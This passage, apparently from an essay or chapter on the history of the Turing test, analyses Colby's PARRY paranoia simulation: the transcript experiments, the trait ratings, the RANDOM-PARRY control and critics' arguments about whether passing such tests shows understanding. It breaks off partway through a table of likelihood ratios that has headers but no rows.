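Here k is the number of judges who read each pair, and r is how strongly their answers correlate, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If 41 replies were spread over eight pairs, k would be about 5. Colby and Hilf gave only the totals, so r is unknown. With an invented value of 0.1, the 41 psychiatrists would count as 29 independent judges, and their interval would be 33 to 69 per cent. With 0.4, they would count as about 16, and the interval would be 27 to 76 per cent. The scores in the first experiment did cluster strongly. Just over half of their variation was between groups of judges who had read different pairs, though most of that came from the contrast between the weak and strong versions.

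Readers can agree completely about each pair of transcripts and still have an overall score near 50 per cent. If all the readers confidently recognised the program in four pairs, and all were just as confident but wrong in the other four, half their answers would be right, as if they had guessed. Yet they would have seen a clear difference between the transcripts in every pair, but in half of them mistaken the program for the patient.

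Only 41 of the 100 psychiatrists and 67 of the 100 computer scientists answered. People who enjoy such puzzles may have been more likely to reply, or those who found the task hopeless may have thrown the letter away. It is hard to say which way this would have shifted the result. The group calculated its intervals as if those who replied were a random sample of each profession, so the intervals don't account for this uncertainty.

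### Twelve traits instead of one question

Colby's group was more interested in where PARRY went wrong than in whether it passed. For the next experiment, Colby and Hilf mailed pairs of transcripts to another 400 psychiatrists and asked for dimension ratings, which are scores from 0 to 9 for a single trait. They divided the judges into three groups, and each judge scored every reply on four of the twelve traits. Around 40 judges scored each trait.

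Seven of the twelve traits showed a clear difference. These are the average scores:

| Trait | Patients | PARRY |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic noncomprehension | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Thought disorder | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Bizarreness | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Anger | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Mistrust | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Suspiciousness | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Delusions | 3.1 | 1.5 |

Linguistic noncomprehension means failing to understand what the other person said, and thought disorder means disconnected or hard-to-follow thinking. Each of these seven differences would arise by chance less than once in a hundred comparisons. With twelve traits compared, chance alone would produce even one difference that strong in only about one experiment in nine.

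PARRY was more mistrustful and suspicious than the patients, but less deluded. This is not very surprising if these transcripts came from the same eight interviews. Five of the interviewers had met the weak version, which only hinted at its beliefs about gangsters, while the patient who appeared most often may well have been the man who talked openly about the Hell's Angels. The differences may therefore reflect which version and which patient the judges happened to read about, as well as anything general about PARRY and paranoia.

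None of the other five traits showed a significant difference. They were fear, organic brain syndrome (signs of physical damage to the brain), ideas of reference (taking ordinary events as secretly about oneself), depression and mania. The averages for fear were almost identical, at about 2.7 each. The results for depression and mania mean very little because, according to *Validation*, the judges did not agree significantly with one another about those traits. Judges who cannot agree on what they are measuring will usually fail to find a difference even when there is one.

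The first row matters most for the question of understanding. Psychiatrists could see from the transcripts that PARRY had more trouble than the patients following what the interviewer meant. Why, then, did another group of psychiatrists do no better than chance at picking out the machine?

A judge can score noncomprehension just by noticing that some replies miss the point, but to identify the machine, the judge must also decide whether those replies suggest a program or a patient. Computers misunderstand people, but very disturbed patients may also answer strangely, and a psychiatrist in 1972 had seen many more patients than programs. If one judge took an irrelevant reply as a sign of the program and another took it as a sign of the patient, their answers would cancel out.

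This explanation fits both results, but the experiments do not prove it, because the group never published the judges' reasons for their answers to the machine question. The first experiment offers some support, because the interviewer who heard a non sequitur thought the patient was being defensive.

### Replies at random

Colby and Hilf then built a control program, RANDOM-PARRY, which printed PARRY's sentences at random, whatever the interviewer typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it. The group paired the transcripts with interviews of patients and mailed them to 200 more psychiatrists, who had to say which was the machine and score several traits.

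Sixty-nine answered the machine question, and 34 of them (49 per cent) were right. In other words, they did about as well against a program that ignored everything it was told as the earlier psychiatrists had done against PARRY. *Validation* draws the conclusion that if a poor model passes a test, the test is probably weak. (The chapter gives a confidence interval of 39 to 63 per cent, but that range belongs to the 35 wrong answers. For the right ones it should be 37 to 61.)

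The psychiatrists who could not recognise RANDOM-PARRY as a program still saw clearly that something was wrong with it. They gave it about 5.9 for thought disorder and 4.9 for bizarreness, both far above the patients' scores. They gave it only 2.8 out of 9 for linguistic noncomprehension, although its replies did not depend on anything the interviewers typed. They apparently attributed most of the incoherence to illness, even though they knew that one of the two "patients" was a machine.

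RANDOM-PARRY also had an advantage over a random selection of English sentences, because PARRY's builders had written every line for the same character and most of the lines were about the same few subjects. Many of them, such as a suspicious question about the interviewer's motives, can follow almost anything. Even in random order, the lines may have sounded like somebody preoccupied and very unwell.

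Comparing the two programs' scores shows what PARRY's pattern matching and simulated emotions contributed. PARRY scored significantly lower than RANDOM-PARRY on thought disorder and bizarreness, so choosing replies by rule did make the conversation look more orderly. PARRY also scored about 0.6 points lower on noncomprehension, but that difference was not significant. Colby and Hilf placed PARRY between the random program and the patients on all three traits and described it as significantly better than the random version, but by their own calculation the difference was significant only for thought disorder and bizarreness.

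PARRY may still have followed the conversation better than a program choosing at random. Here too, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. A calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range for the true gap in noncomprehension of 0.3 points in RANDOM-PARRY's favour to 1.5 points in PARRY's. Only two psychiatrists had interviewed RANDOM-PARRY, so one unlucky conversation could have a large effect on the result. The judges who scored RANDOM-PARRY also knew about the program, but the reports do not mention whether those who scored PARRY on the twelve traits did.

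The results for the two programs differed even less on the machine question. Psychiatrists were right 51 per cent of the time with PARRY and 49 per cent with RANDOM-PARRY. With so few judges, that 2-point gap is uncertain by roughly 19 percentage points in either direction, so PARRY could have been considerably more or less convincing than RANDOM-PARRY without this test detecting it.

The human respondents were part of the difficulty. Colby and colleagues reported that in informal trials, ordinary judges could not distinguish a human respondent from a program with limited language when the human joked, was sarcastic or ignored the usual courtesies of conversation. A judge needs some idea of how the person should sound. That idea is likely to be vague when the person is a paranoid patient on a locked ward, typing to a stranger, so a program can escape detection without being very good.

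### When judges could ask the questions

In the experiments up to 1973, no judge both knew about the program and could question it. The eight interviewers could ask anything, but they thought they were talking to patients. The psychiatrists and computer scientists who knew that one of the two interviewees was a machine could only read the transcripts.

The group arranged it this way so that interviewers would ask about the patient's illness, not set traps for a program. This makes sense in a test of a theory of paranoia, but it makes a transcript test much easier to pass than Turing's game, where the interrogator can follow up a suspicious answer. Someone reading a finished interview can't do that. An interrogator who wondered whether Harold Smith understood the word "hospital" could have asked him what the food was like, or who slept in the next bed.

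Colby and Hilf recognised this, and wrote that the ideal judges would be experts in both psychiatry and computer science who held the interviews themselves. They said the 1971 program would not pass such a test because of its limited grasp of language and concepts. In their 1973 memo, they again allowed that judges who did their own interviewing might detect the program, but thought that arranging enough interviews would take too much effort for what they would learn. Knowing that judges had detected the program would not tell them which part of it to repair.

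In 1979 Jon Heiser, Colby and colleagues published an interactive test of whether psychiatrists can distinguish a computer simulation of paranoia from the real thing. Colby returned to the experiment in his 1981 article *Modeling a paranoid mind*, and Rapp (1990) summarised his account in an online post, *PARRY, THE DOCTOR, and the Turing Test*. Psychiatrists interviewed a real patient and PARRY through a terminal, for 30 to 60 minutes each, a few days apart. After each exchange they decided whether they were talking to a person or the program, and said how confident they were. In the end five decisions were right and five were wrong.

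The number of judges is uncertain. Rapp understood Colby to mean that there were ten psychiatrists, five of whom got the answer right. But Rapp also remarked that Colby reported five psychiatrists diagnosing both of their patients as paranoid and didn't mention what the other five thought. There may have been only five psychiatrists, since five who each judged two interviews would also have made ten decisions.

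Ten decisions cannot settle much in either case. The 95 per cent confidence interval for five right out of ten runs from about 19 to 81 per cent. The psychiatrists would have needed nine right answers to do better than chance by the usual standard. Even if they could recognise the program 75 per cent of the time, they would have reached nine in only about a quarter of such experiments. If only five people took part, the evidence is weaker still, because two decisions by the same person are likely to be related.

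Even so, this test came closer to Turing's game than any of the others. The judges could choose their questions and had much longer than Turing's five minutes, but their results give no sign that they could tell the program from a person. Colby's group had rewritten the program several times since 1971, so the result does not contradict the prediction that the first version would have failed.

The judges were still psychiatrists conducting a diagnostic interview, which tends to stay close to the subjects PARRY's builders had prepared for. Rapp printed part of a conversation that went slightly beyond those subjects. Someone asked PARRY how it would support itself after leaving hospital, and whether it could pay the rent and buy food. PARRY replied, "It's about eight o'clock."

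## What Colby claimed and how his critics answered

Few patients would answer a question about paying the rent by giving the time. Colby could accept such failures because he presented PARRY as a model of one disorder, not of a whole person. He defended that position at length twice, first in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, a laboratory memo of September 1974 in which he answered each of the objections he considered serious. By then people had held thousands of interviews with various versions of the program over the ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet, so critics had had many chances to try it. He defended it again in 1981, when *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published his article *Modeling a paranoid mind* with commentaries by other researchers and his response.

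### A simulation, not a person

Colby called PARRY "a model, a simulation, an imitation, a mind-like artifact". A model in his sense leaves out most of its subject and only approximates the rest. It can also do some things better than its subject. For example, PARRY never forgot anything it had stored during an interview, which Colby allowed because he was not studying forgetting.

Colby regarded a Turing-like test as a proper test of a simulation, because the way to test a simulation is to compare its output with that of the people it simulates. If psychiatrists see the same amount of suspicion in both, the simulation is good in that respect. He thought it was a weak test of the theory behind the program, because different sets of rules can produce the same replies. One program might attack the interviewer when a number representing shame crosses a threshold, and another whenever he mentions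 school. If the only humiliating questions in an interview were about school, the transcripts could be identical.

Colby thought it less useful to ask judges whether they were talking to a machine, because that gives only a yes or no and the builders wanted a list of faults. His memo adds that nobody had systematically worked out what distinguishes human behaviour over a teletype, so judges accept "almost anything" as human. Psychiatrists, by contrast, largely agree on what counts as paranoid.

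Colby and Hilf (1972) had been less guarded. They wrote in their abstract that expert judges "could not correctly distinguish" the model from actual patients, without mentioning that fooling the judges might be easy. Two years later, after RANDOM-PARRY had done about as well as PARRY, Colby wrote that the machine question was not a stringent test. His later opinion has better support. Anyone who cites the 1972 result as proof that PARRY understood its interviewers is relying on a test that Colby himself came to consider undemanding.

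Colby preferred to ask whether researchers could measure a model's faults and then reduce them. He also thought psychiatry students could practise on PARRY for hours before they met patients, and learn which remarks make a suspicious person hold back information or walk out. For that purpose, the program has to react to a tactless question roughly as a patient would, but it doesn't have to understand the question.

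### Where Colby claimed more

Some of his other remarks go beyond this modest position. Critics complained that PARRY only matched patterns and did not analyse sentences. Colby replied that programs built on grammar were too fragile for unrestricted conversation, whereas PARRY's recogniser could ignore some of the words "and still grasp the meaning of the message". By 1974 the recogniser replaced words with more general ones, step by step, until the result matched a stored pattern exactly or nearly. For example, "What do you do for a living?" and "What sort of work do you do?" might end up as the same pattern.

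Grasping a meaning, in this sense, is sorting differently worded messages into one class when they ask for the same thing. This ability is useful, and it is part of understanding if that means responding appropriately, but it goes wrong easily. A recogniser that skipped "never" in "I never said you were crazy" would classify the denial as an insult. The class for questions about work also leads only to some prepared lines about a post office. It has no connection to letters, wages or getting up early, which are part of what a person has in mind when asked about a job.

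Colby knew that some people would deny that a model "knows" anything about a topic even if it could answer 50 questions on it by rule. He attributed this to a dispute among AI researchers at the time over whether to store knowledge as procedures or as statements of fact, and concluded that the choice was a matter of "personal style and efficiency". That is a reasonable answer for an engineer choosing a format, but the critics doubted whether a program knows anything in either format, and Colby didn't really address that doubt.

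Colby also suggested that a program may know what it is doing if one level of it monitors another. For example, one level might choose the replies while a second records those choices, compares them with the program's aims and corrects the first when it goes wrong. Such a program could report why it had attacked the interviewer, and perhaps stop. The 1974 version of PARRY worked a little like this. It tracked the shame that its own conclusions produced and reversed any conclusion that produced too much.

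Monitoring of this kind is probably part of what people mean when they say someone knows what he is doing. But it gives a program information only about its own workings. A photocopier can detect a paper jam and show which tray to open, but nobody thinks it can read the page. Adding a second level to monitor PARRY's first level would not have given the program any better understanding of what a hospital is.

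### How much did PARRY know?

One group of critics called PARRY an illusion. As Colby reports their argument, people bring many unstated expectations to a conversation, so a few good answers persuade them that the program could answer all the other questions a person can. This inference is sound when the speaker is a person, because someone who has learned enough to explain how a bookie cheated him has almost certainly also learned to count his change and say what a horse eats. PARRY could tell the story about the bookie but lacked this other knowledge.

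Weizenbaum had described the same habit in 1967. People credit whoever they are talking to with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability, all of which he called "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". But he added that the speaker will not defend the illusion of being understood "against all odds", so enough bad answers will break it. How long the illusion lasts therefore depends on what the speaker asks, and a diagnostic interview about a patient's troubles covered most of the subjects for which PARRY had lines ready.

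Colby accepted that PARRY knew too little to pass for a whole person, and asked how much knowledge would be enough. Adding "tomes of facts" would be trivial in theory, he wrote, but belief simulations and theorem-proving programs had shown that extra facts can worsen performance unless the procedures that use them also improve. He cared more about how a program organises its facts. He inferred from PARRY's good performance on some topics that it was doing the right things there and "could do well in other domains that are functionally similar".

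The first part of this answer is reasonable, since a model of paranoia doesn't need general knowledge about, say, cookery. The second part is a prediction, and Colby offered no test of it. His group could have given PARRY a new grievance, such as a quarrel with a landlord, adding the necessary vocabulary and facts but leaving the rules unchanged. Psychiatrists could then have scored the new conversations against the old ones.

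In his 1981 commentary Kochen gave dialogues in which PARRY failed once the talk left its prepared subjects. A few dialogues can't show how often this happened, but a few clear failures on ordinary topics are enough to support the critics' claim that PARRY's competence did not extend as a person's would. Colby's defence answers this objection to PARRY as a model of paranoia, but it doesn't justify inferring from the good answers that the program understood the words in them.

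### The canned replies

Colby took another criticism more seriously than most, calling it "weighty". PARRY's programmers had written lines that any psychiatrist would find hostile or suspicious. If psychiatrists made their diagnosis from those lines alone, the theory of humiliation and the model's rules were, as Colby put it, "excess baggage". Similarly, an actor whose mind is elsewhere can sound witty because a playwright wrote him witty lines.

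Colby replied that a program with a list of lines still needs a way to choose among them, and that choosing at random works badly. On the scale for thought disorder, psychiatrists gave the program that chose at random an average of 5.94 out of 9 and the patients 2.99. A version of PARRY had scored 3.78.

These figures make PARRY look closer to the patients than it was, because the 2.99 came from the judges who compared patients with the random program. The judges who scored PARRY rated their patients at only about 2.3. They therefore rated PARRY about 1.5 points more disordered than their patients, while the other judges rated the random program about 3 points more disordered than theirs. Choosing the lines by rule instead of at random removed roughly half of the excess disorder.

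So the rules had some effect, and the canned lines alone can't explain PARRY's performance. But Colby needed to show more than this, because PARRY chose its lines by keywords and lists of topics as well as by its simulated emotions. Answering a question about work with a line about work might account for the whole improvement. To test this, the group would have needed a third program with the same lines and the same recogniser, but with fear, anger and mistrust held at a fixed level. The comparison between the weak and strong versions comes closest, but those versions differed in their delusions as well as their emotions. Everything the group published is consistent with a moderate form of the criticism, that good lines and simple topic-matching explain most of PARRY's performance.

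Who composed the sentences also matters to whether PARRY understood them. When the strong version printed "You know, they know me", it was using a line that a programmer had written earlier by imagining what a frightened man would say. A judge who sensed a mind behind that sentence was sensing the programmer's. PARRY chose when to print it, so any case that PARRY understood has to rest on how good such choices were.

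Colby agreed that a program that built its replies phrase by phrase, or even word by word, would be better than one that printed whole sentences, provided that the theory's rules helped shape the wording. This condition matters because ELIZA built many of its sentences from pieces of what the user had typed, and doing so gave it no more knowledge of the topic.

### The same behaviour from a different mechanism

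PARRY might also talk like a paranoid patient without containing anything like the processes that make a patient paranoid. Colby agreed, calling this "so true as to be an A-I truism". He argued that when scientists can't observe a mechanism, they have to guess at it, and that they should treat the guess as an analogy and look for experiments that make it more or less plausible.

Colby suggested a test of his theory that paranoid thinking is a way of avoiding humiliation. If the theory is right, someone who becomes less sensitive to humiliation should have less need of such thinking. Therapists already treated anxiety with desensitisation, which is gradual and repeated exposure to the thing a patient dreads. They could try the same with humiliation and see whether the suspicions faded. Success would favour Colby's theory over a rival he mentioned, that paranoia is love transformed into hate,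 because the rival gives no obvious reason to expect that result.

The experiment would involve patients and therapists. It would not require running PARRY, and no number of convincing transcripts could replace it. This is consistent with Colby's view that a Turing-like test reveals little about a theory, and it shows how much he had conceded. He also granted that the program described only how a paranoid system works, not how a person becomes paranoid, though he pointed out that doctors treated diabetes with insulin without knowing its cause.

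Likewise, if matching behaviour does not show that PARRY and the patients shared the mechanism of paranoia, it does not show that they shared the mechanism of understanding. Understanding might be different if it consists entirely in responding well, or if nothing else could produce such responses, but either argument would need a program that responded well across many subjects, and PARRY did not. Colby endorsed this criticism about mechanism more fully than any other, and the philosopher Keith Gunderson pressed a related one in his 1981 commentary.

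### Paranoia as an excuse

When a program plays a paranoid patient, interviewers can take some of its mistakes, such as evasions and changes of subject, for symptoms. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it would be if the program had to imitate a healthy person.

Weizenbaum was well placed to notice this, since he had given ELIZA a similar excuse by casting it as a psychiatrist. In 1974 he attacked Colby's method with a parody, in a letter to *Communications of the ACM* headed "Automating psychotherapy". He announced a program that simulated infantile autism by not responding at all, which he said was how an autistic patient behaves. He claimed that psychiatrists had seen the program and diagnosed autism, and that it had the advantage of running on a typewriter with no computer attached.

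This is a crude picture of autism, but the logic of the joke is clear. If a model succeeds whenever experts name the intended disorder, then an unplugged typewriter successfully models a disorder whose main sign is silence. The parody works best against Colby's informal evidence, that dozens of clinicians had interviewed PARRY and called it paranoid. It is less fair to the formal tests, in which judges compared the program with patients and scored it reply by reply. Unlike the typewriter, PARRY also had to produce replies when the interviewer expected them.

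Even so, Weizenbaum's silent typewriter shows that a successful imitation proves less when the person imitated would say little or isn't expected to make much sense. PARRY's post office clerk is harder to imitate than a patient who says nothing, but easier than the player in Turing's game, who must be ready to discuss sonnets and chess.

Weizenbaum separately opposed machine psychotherapy, even if it turned out to cure people. Lobotomy "cured" certain disorders too, he wrote, and he asked what harm it did to the patient and the surgeon. This argument is about how people ought to use computers, and it doesn't depend on whether PARRY understood what was typed to it.

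Critics charged that PARRY's paranoia excused its nonsense, and Colby replied that real paranoid patients mostly make sense. A man who believes that a motorcycle gang has ordered his death can still explain how he came to the hospital and follow the doctor's next question. His trouble is what he believes, and he can discuss it coherently. The dimension ratings support Colby on this point, since psychiatrists thought that the patients followed the interviewer better than PARRY did.

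If paranoid patients seldom give irrelevant answers, judges who know such patients should count those answers against a program. But the judges did not do so reliably when they had to pick out the machine, even when it was RANDOM-PARRY. Colby was right about how patients talk, but the objection is about how much the judges would excuse, and his own control experiment suggests they would excuse a great deal.

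### Rivals, judges and easy tests

The last major criticism was that PARRY had passed because the tests were weak. Three of the 1981 commentators gave specific reasons.

Lindsay pointed out that in Turing's test the human rival cooperates and the judge knows what is going on. Colby's patients were answering a doctor's questions and had no particular reason to prove themselves human. A rival who wanted to help could refer back to a remark from ten minutes earlier, joke about the question he had just heard, or explain how he had misread it. PARRY's stock phrases would have looked much poorer beside such replies. The interactive test of 1979 dealt with Lindsay's objection about the judge by letting psychiatrists who knew about the program ask their own questions. The objection about the rival stands, because the test still used a patient.

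Abelson, whose graded version of the imitation game Colby's group had quoted in 1971, objected that the judges had no theory of how a machine's answers would differ from a patient's. Wine tasters who know that one of two glasses comes from a new process, but not how it changes the taste, may all notice a difference and still split evenly over which wine is the new one. Something similar may have happened to the psychiatrists, who could see that PARRY followed the conversation less well than the patients did but were no better than chance at identifying the machine.

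If Abelson's explanation were complete, computer scientists should have done better, because they knew more about how programs fail. But they also did no better than chance. This is some evidence against his explanation, but not strong evidence, because many computer scientists in 1972 would never have seen a program that held a conversation, and most would have had no theory of how a paranoid patient talks.

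Maher objected that the experiments had really tested the psychiatrists. Any such result depends on the judge as well as the program, and if a judge can't pick out random replies, failing to pick out PARRY shows very little about the program. Maher's reading is hard to reject when the question is whether the machine understands.

It fits the ratings of paranoia less well, since those scores separated paranoid patients from others and the strong version of PARRY from the weak one. Psychiatrists could evidently measure paranoia in a typed conversation. Nobody had checked beforehand whether they could also detect machines, and they couldn't. Colby's decision to rely on ratings therefore looks sound, but PARRY became famous because his judges failed to tell it from a patient, a task they were not equipped for.

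Colby agreed in 1974 that stronger tests were "certainly needed" and asked his critics to suggest some. He also observed, with some justification, that most AI models of the time had been tested only on whether they looked plausible. He thought his own strongest test was to have judges rate successive versions of PARRY alongside patients, so that his group could see how much the program had improved and how much further it had to go.

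One such study bears directly on understanding, at least as other people can observe it. Psychiatrists and graduate students scored linguistic comprehension from 0 to 9, giving an older version of PARRY an average of 5.25, a newer one 5.48 and the patients 7.42. Colby reported that the improvement was statistically significant and that the two groups of raters agreed. The new version had closed about a tenth of the gap between the old program and the patients.

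## The case for judging understanding by conversation

When psychiatrists scored PARRY's comprehension from 0 to 9, they assumed that people can tell from a conversation how well someone has understood it. Hardly anyone objects to this assumption when both parties are human. A doctor relies on it when she asks a patient to repeat dosing instructions in his own words. The behavioural standard extends the assumption to machines by holding that a system's performance in conversation decides, or is good evidence of, whether it understands. Some of the standard's best-known defenders thought poorly of the tests that PARRY passed.

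### Turing's oral examination

In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it. He thought a machine could at most signal pleasure or grief artificially, which he called "an easy contrivance".

Turing replied that if the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man. This is solipsism, the view that a person can be certain only of his own mind. Turing granted that it may be the most logical view. But if everyone held it, A would believe that A thinks and B does not, while B would believe the opposite. Turing wrote that people usually avoid this argument by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

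A critic who demands certainty about machines must also give up certainty about other people. But the courtesy of assuming that other people understand isn't evidence that machines do. Turing's comparison with an oral examination gives a better reason to judge machines by conversation. An examiner asks a poet whether "a spring day" would do as well in the sonnet line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The poet answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the poet says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner gets the poet to agree that Dickens's Mr Pickwick is a reminder of Christmas, and points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The poet replies that the examiner can't be serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one.

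Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that kept this up "an easy contrivance", a phrase that suits a machine playing a recording of a sonnet. The author in the example has to know about metre, flattery and Dickens, and each question depends on the previous answer. A student who had memorised an essay on the poem might answer the question about spring, but would probably be lost when Mr Pickwick came up.

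PARRY also faced follow-up questions. In an interview printed in *Validation*, the strong version of PARRY asked the psychiatrist whether he knew how the underworld operates. When he asked why it had brought up the underworld, PARRY replied, "What information do you have on the underworld?" An examiner would have marked this as a failure to answer, but the psychiatrist called it "evasiveness about my evasiveness" and said it was common with paranoia.

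Turing's reply to Jefferson works better for understanding than for feeling. Questions about a sonnet can reveal whether its author knows what the lines mean. But Jefferson also wanted a machine that felt grief, and a machine might answer every question well and feel nothing. Turing admitted that there was some mystery about consciousness, but he didn't think anyone had to solve it before deciding whether machines could do well in his game.

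### Evidence instead of a definition

In *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (1976), the philosopher James Moor argued that passing the test would be good evidence that a machine thinks, just as what people say and do is evidence of what they think. This evidence would be inductive, so later evidence could overturn it. Moor defended the same position in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001), where he rejected the common idea that the test defines thinking.

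Proudfoot points out in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* that Moor's reading does not require us to ignore a machine's poor performances in later games because it did well in one. Nor does it require us to credit intelligence to the lookup-table machine, an imaginary device that finds all its replies in storage. Block adds in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that a machine may pass by accident. Moor's argument therefore needs two inferences, one from a pass to a lasting ability and another from that ability to understanding. Repeating the test supports the first inference much more than the second.

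Douglas Stalker objected to Moor in 1978 that a computer's program and circuits explain its behaviour better than thoughts do, but both kinds of explanation can be true. Even if a scientist traced a chess player's hand movement nerve by nerve, it would still be true that the player moved her bishop to threaten the queen. The explanation by thoughts is worth keeping if it helps predict what she will do next, for instance if her opponent blocks the attack. Stalker's objection is more convincing about PARRY. PARRY's line about nobody having power over gangsters came from a list of topics, and adding that the program understood something would not help anyone predict its behaviour.

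Proudfoot bases her own objection to Moor on a 1948 report in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept", because whether people see it in something depends partly on their own state of mind and training. Turing described an experiment in which a poor chess player faces either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person who works out moves by following written rules. The player may find it quite hard to tell which opponent he has, and Turing had tried something similar himself. Someone who knew the rules would be little tempted to see intelligence in the moves. Proudfoot concludes that, for Turing, a machine's intelligence depends partly on how interrogators respond to it, which leaves no independent fact that passing the test could be evidence for.

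This may well be right about Turing, but it fits understanding badly. A judge who took RANDOM-PARRY for a patient, and then learnt that it ignored every word typed to it, would say that he had been wrong, not that it had understood until that moment. People treat understanding as something they can be mistaken about, so Moor's account is more useful for PARRY.

### Dennett and the freedom to ask anything

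Moor's inference is strong only if systems without understanding seldom pass. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a reason to expect this in *Can Machines Think?*, a 1985 chapter. He argued that nothing could win the imitation game when the judge was free to ask anything unless it could also do indefinitely many other intelligent things. He called this the "quick-probe assumption" because it implies that a short test reveals a great deal about untested abilities.

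Dennett compared the Turing test to a test for great cities. A city passes if a visitor on a randomly chosen day can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. These things aren't what makes a city great, but a city that has them all will almost certainly have good bookshops and specialist doctors too. A small town could cheat by hiring musicians and athletes and renting a painting, but ordinarily it would have no reason to.

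*The Flawed Turing Test* argues that because the test is famous, the first machines to pass it will be ones designed to do so, and a pass will therefore reveal less about anything else they can do. The essay accepts that confidence in a machine that passes should still grow as the test becomes longer and more complicated. Such a test is harder to prepare for, just as a town in Dennett's comparison can afford to rent one Rembrandt but would soon run out of money if visitors could ask for anything they liked.

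Conversation requires broad knowledge because people leave so much unsaid. Dennett borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence." "They" means the group, but it would mean the committee if "advocated" were changed to "feared". The grammar is the same either way, so a reader has to know something about committees and marchers to tell who "they" are.

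Dennett also proposed asking a contestant to explain a joke. A man with two wishes asks a genie for a pint of Guinness and is delighted that the glass refills itself, so he uses his second wish for another one. To explain this, the contestant must notice that a second bottomless glass is no use to the man, and that he is too pleased with the first to realise it. stevereads' *Daniel Dennett, Brainchildren* (2010), a review of the essay collection that reprints the chapter, summarises Dennett's point that sounding intelligent takes experience of the world, humour, a sense of context and many abilities that people use without noticing.

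A stock of good replies doesn't help much either, because whether a reply is good depends on the request. In *The Turing test as interactive proof*, Shieber mentions Block's example of a judge who types "Let's see you talk nonsense". A contestant who answers with a sensible remark hasn't done what the judge asked.

This case depends on letting the judge ask anything. In *Turing Tests*, a message to an AI mailing list, Oscar Firschein (1986) reported Dennett's complaint about "cheapened versions" of the test. Dennett thought Turing had meant the test as a philosophical "conversation-stopper", a challenge so hard that even a sceptic would accept a pass. He thought researchers were wrong to use it to evaluate particular programs. Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* likewise treats unrestricted questioning as "the whole idea".

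Dennett tested CYRUS, a narrow program built at Yale University that answered questions as though it were Cyrus Vance, the US secretary of state. It could report on his trips and official dinners, including whether his wife had met the wife of the Israeli prime minister. But when Dennett asked whether it had ever met a female head of state, it could not answer yes or no. Someone who had asked only the questions its builders expected would have got a much better impression of it.

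### Dennett on PARRY's judges

Dennett considered PARRY the only serious attempt up to that time to pass even a severely modified Turing test. But he objected that because the original interviewers did not know a program was involved, they had no motive to ask the sort of question that would easily have exposed it.

He was more impressed by the later experiment, in which psychiatrists knew about the program and questioned it themselves. But they mostly asked the questions psychiatrists usually ask, and he suspected that professional habit had limited them. One of the two interviewees was really ill, and medical ethics discouraged the judges from confusing or upsetting him. They also knew that the program was a model of paranoia, so they may have thought it irrelevant to ask about anything else.

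One judge did try a different kind of question. Asked what "Don't cry over spilled milk" meant, PARRY answered, "Maybe it means you have to watch out for the Mafia." Asked what it would do if it smelled burning in a cinema, it said, "You know, they know me." When the judge asked what it would do with a stamped, addressed letter lying in the street, it asked what else he would like to hear about. Dennett reports that these answers did not make the judge particularly suspicious, though Dennett thought they should have.

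Psychiatrists often ask patients questions like these to assess their reasoning, so even this judge stayed close to his usual practice. PARRY still failed to answer any of them. Nobody tried PARRY on judges determined to expose it, so Dennett's explanation of its success remains untested, but three failures in a row on such ordinary subjects make his explanation plausible.

Shapiro, in *The Turing Test and The Economist*, defends the test provided the interrogator knows that one of the two parties is a computer, and says that the tests of ELIZA and PARRY did not meet this condition. PARRY's first interviewers did not know, but the psychiatrists in the later experiment did, and their results suggest that knowing is not enough. A judge must also be free to ask awkward questions and willing to count a bad answer against the respondent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the machine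 would have to survive such questioning over many trials.

### How much should a pass count?

*Turing's Brainchild*, an introduction to Turing's paper, compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which makes it obvious whether a shot has gone in. But the net does not show how hard the shot was, and difficulty matters just as much in deciding how much a pass on the test should count. That depends on the likelihood ratio, the fraction in the earlier formula for the odds. It is the chance that a machine passes if it understands, divided by the chance that it passes if it doesn't. If the ratio is 1, a pass should not change anyone's opinion.

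RANDOM-PARRY, which could not have understood its interviewers, gives an idea of the ratio for the transcript test. Suppose that a program with understanding would be exactly like a patient in the transcripts. Judges would then mistake it for the patient half the time. They mistook RANDOM-PARRY for the patient in 35 cases out of 69, or 50.7 per cent. Of the 41 psychiatrists who judged PARRY, 20 were wrong and 21 were right. Each wrong answer therefore multiplies the odds by 0.5 ÷ 0.507, and each right answer multiplies them by 0.5 ÷ 0.493:

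(0.5 ÷ 0.507)²⁰ × (0.5 ÷ 0.493)²¹ ≈ 1.02

Someone who initially gave PARRY a 50 per cent chance of understanding should raise that to 50.5 per cent. The estimate is uncertain because RANDOM-PARRY had few judges and only two interviewers. If judges could really spot RANDOM-PARRY 61 per cent of the time, about the highest figure its confidence interval allows, the ratio would be about 2.2 and the probability would rise to 69 per cent. Even that is generous, because the calculation treats 41 readers of a few shared interviews as independent.

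RANDOM-PARRY had the same prepared lines as PARRY. If those lines were good enough to pass the test in random order, PARRY did not need to understand anything to pass it either. One might object that most of the countless other systems without understanding would fail, such as a program that printed only page numbers. But nobody who doubts PARRY's understanding thinks it worked like that. They attribute its success to its prepared lines.

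Free questioning could give a very different ratio. Suppose a judge asks a series of questions on unconnected subjects, and the system passes only if every answer is satisfactory. Suppose also that a system with understanding answers each question satisfactorily 95 per cent of the time, and one without it 50 per cent of the time. If the judge excuses evasive replies as symptoms, the system without understanding might succeed on each question 90 per cent of the time instead. All these figures are invented, and the last column assumes the judge initially put the chance of understanding at 1 per cent.

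| Test | Pass with understanding | Pass without | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
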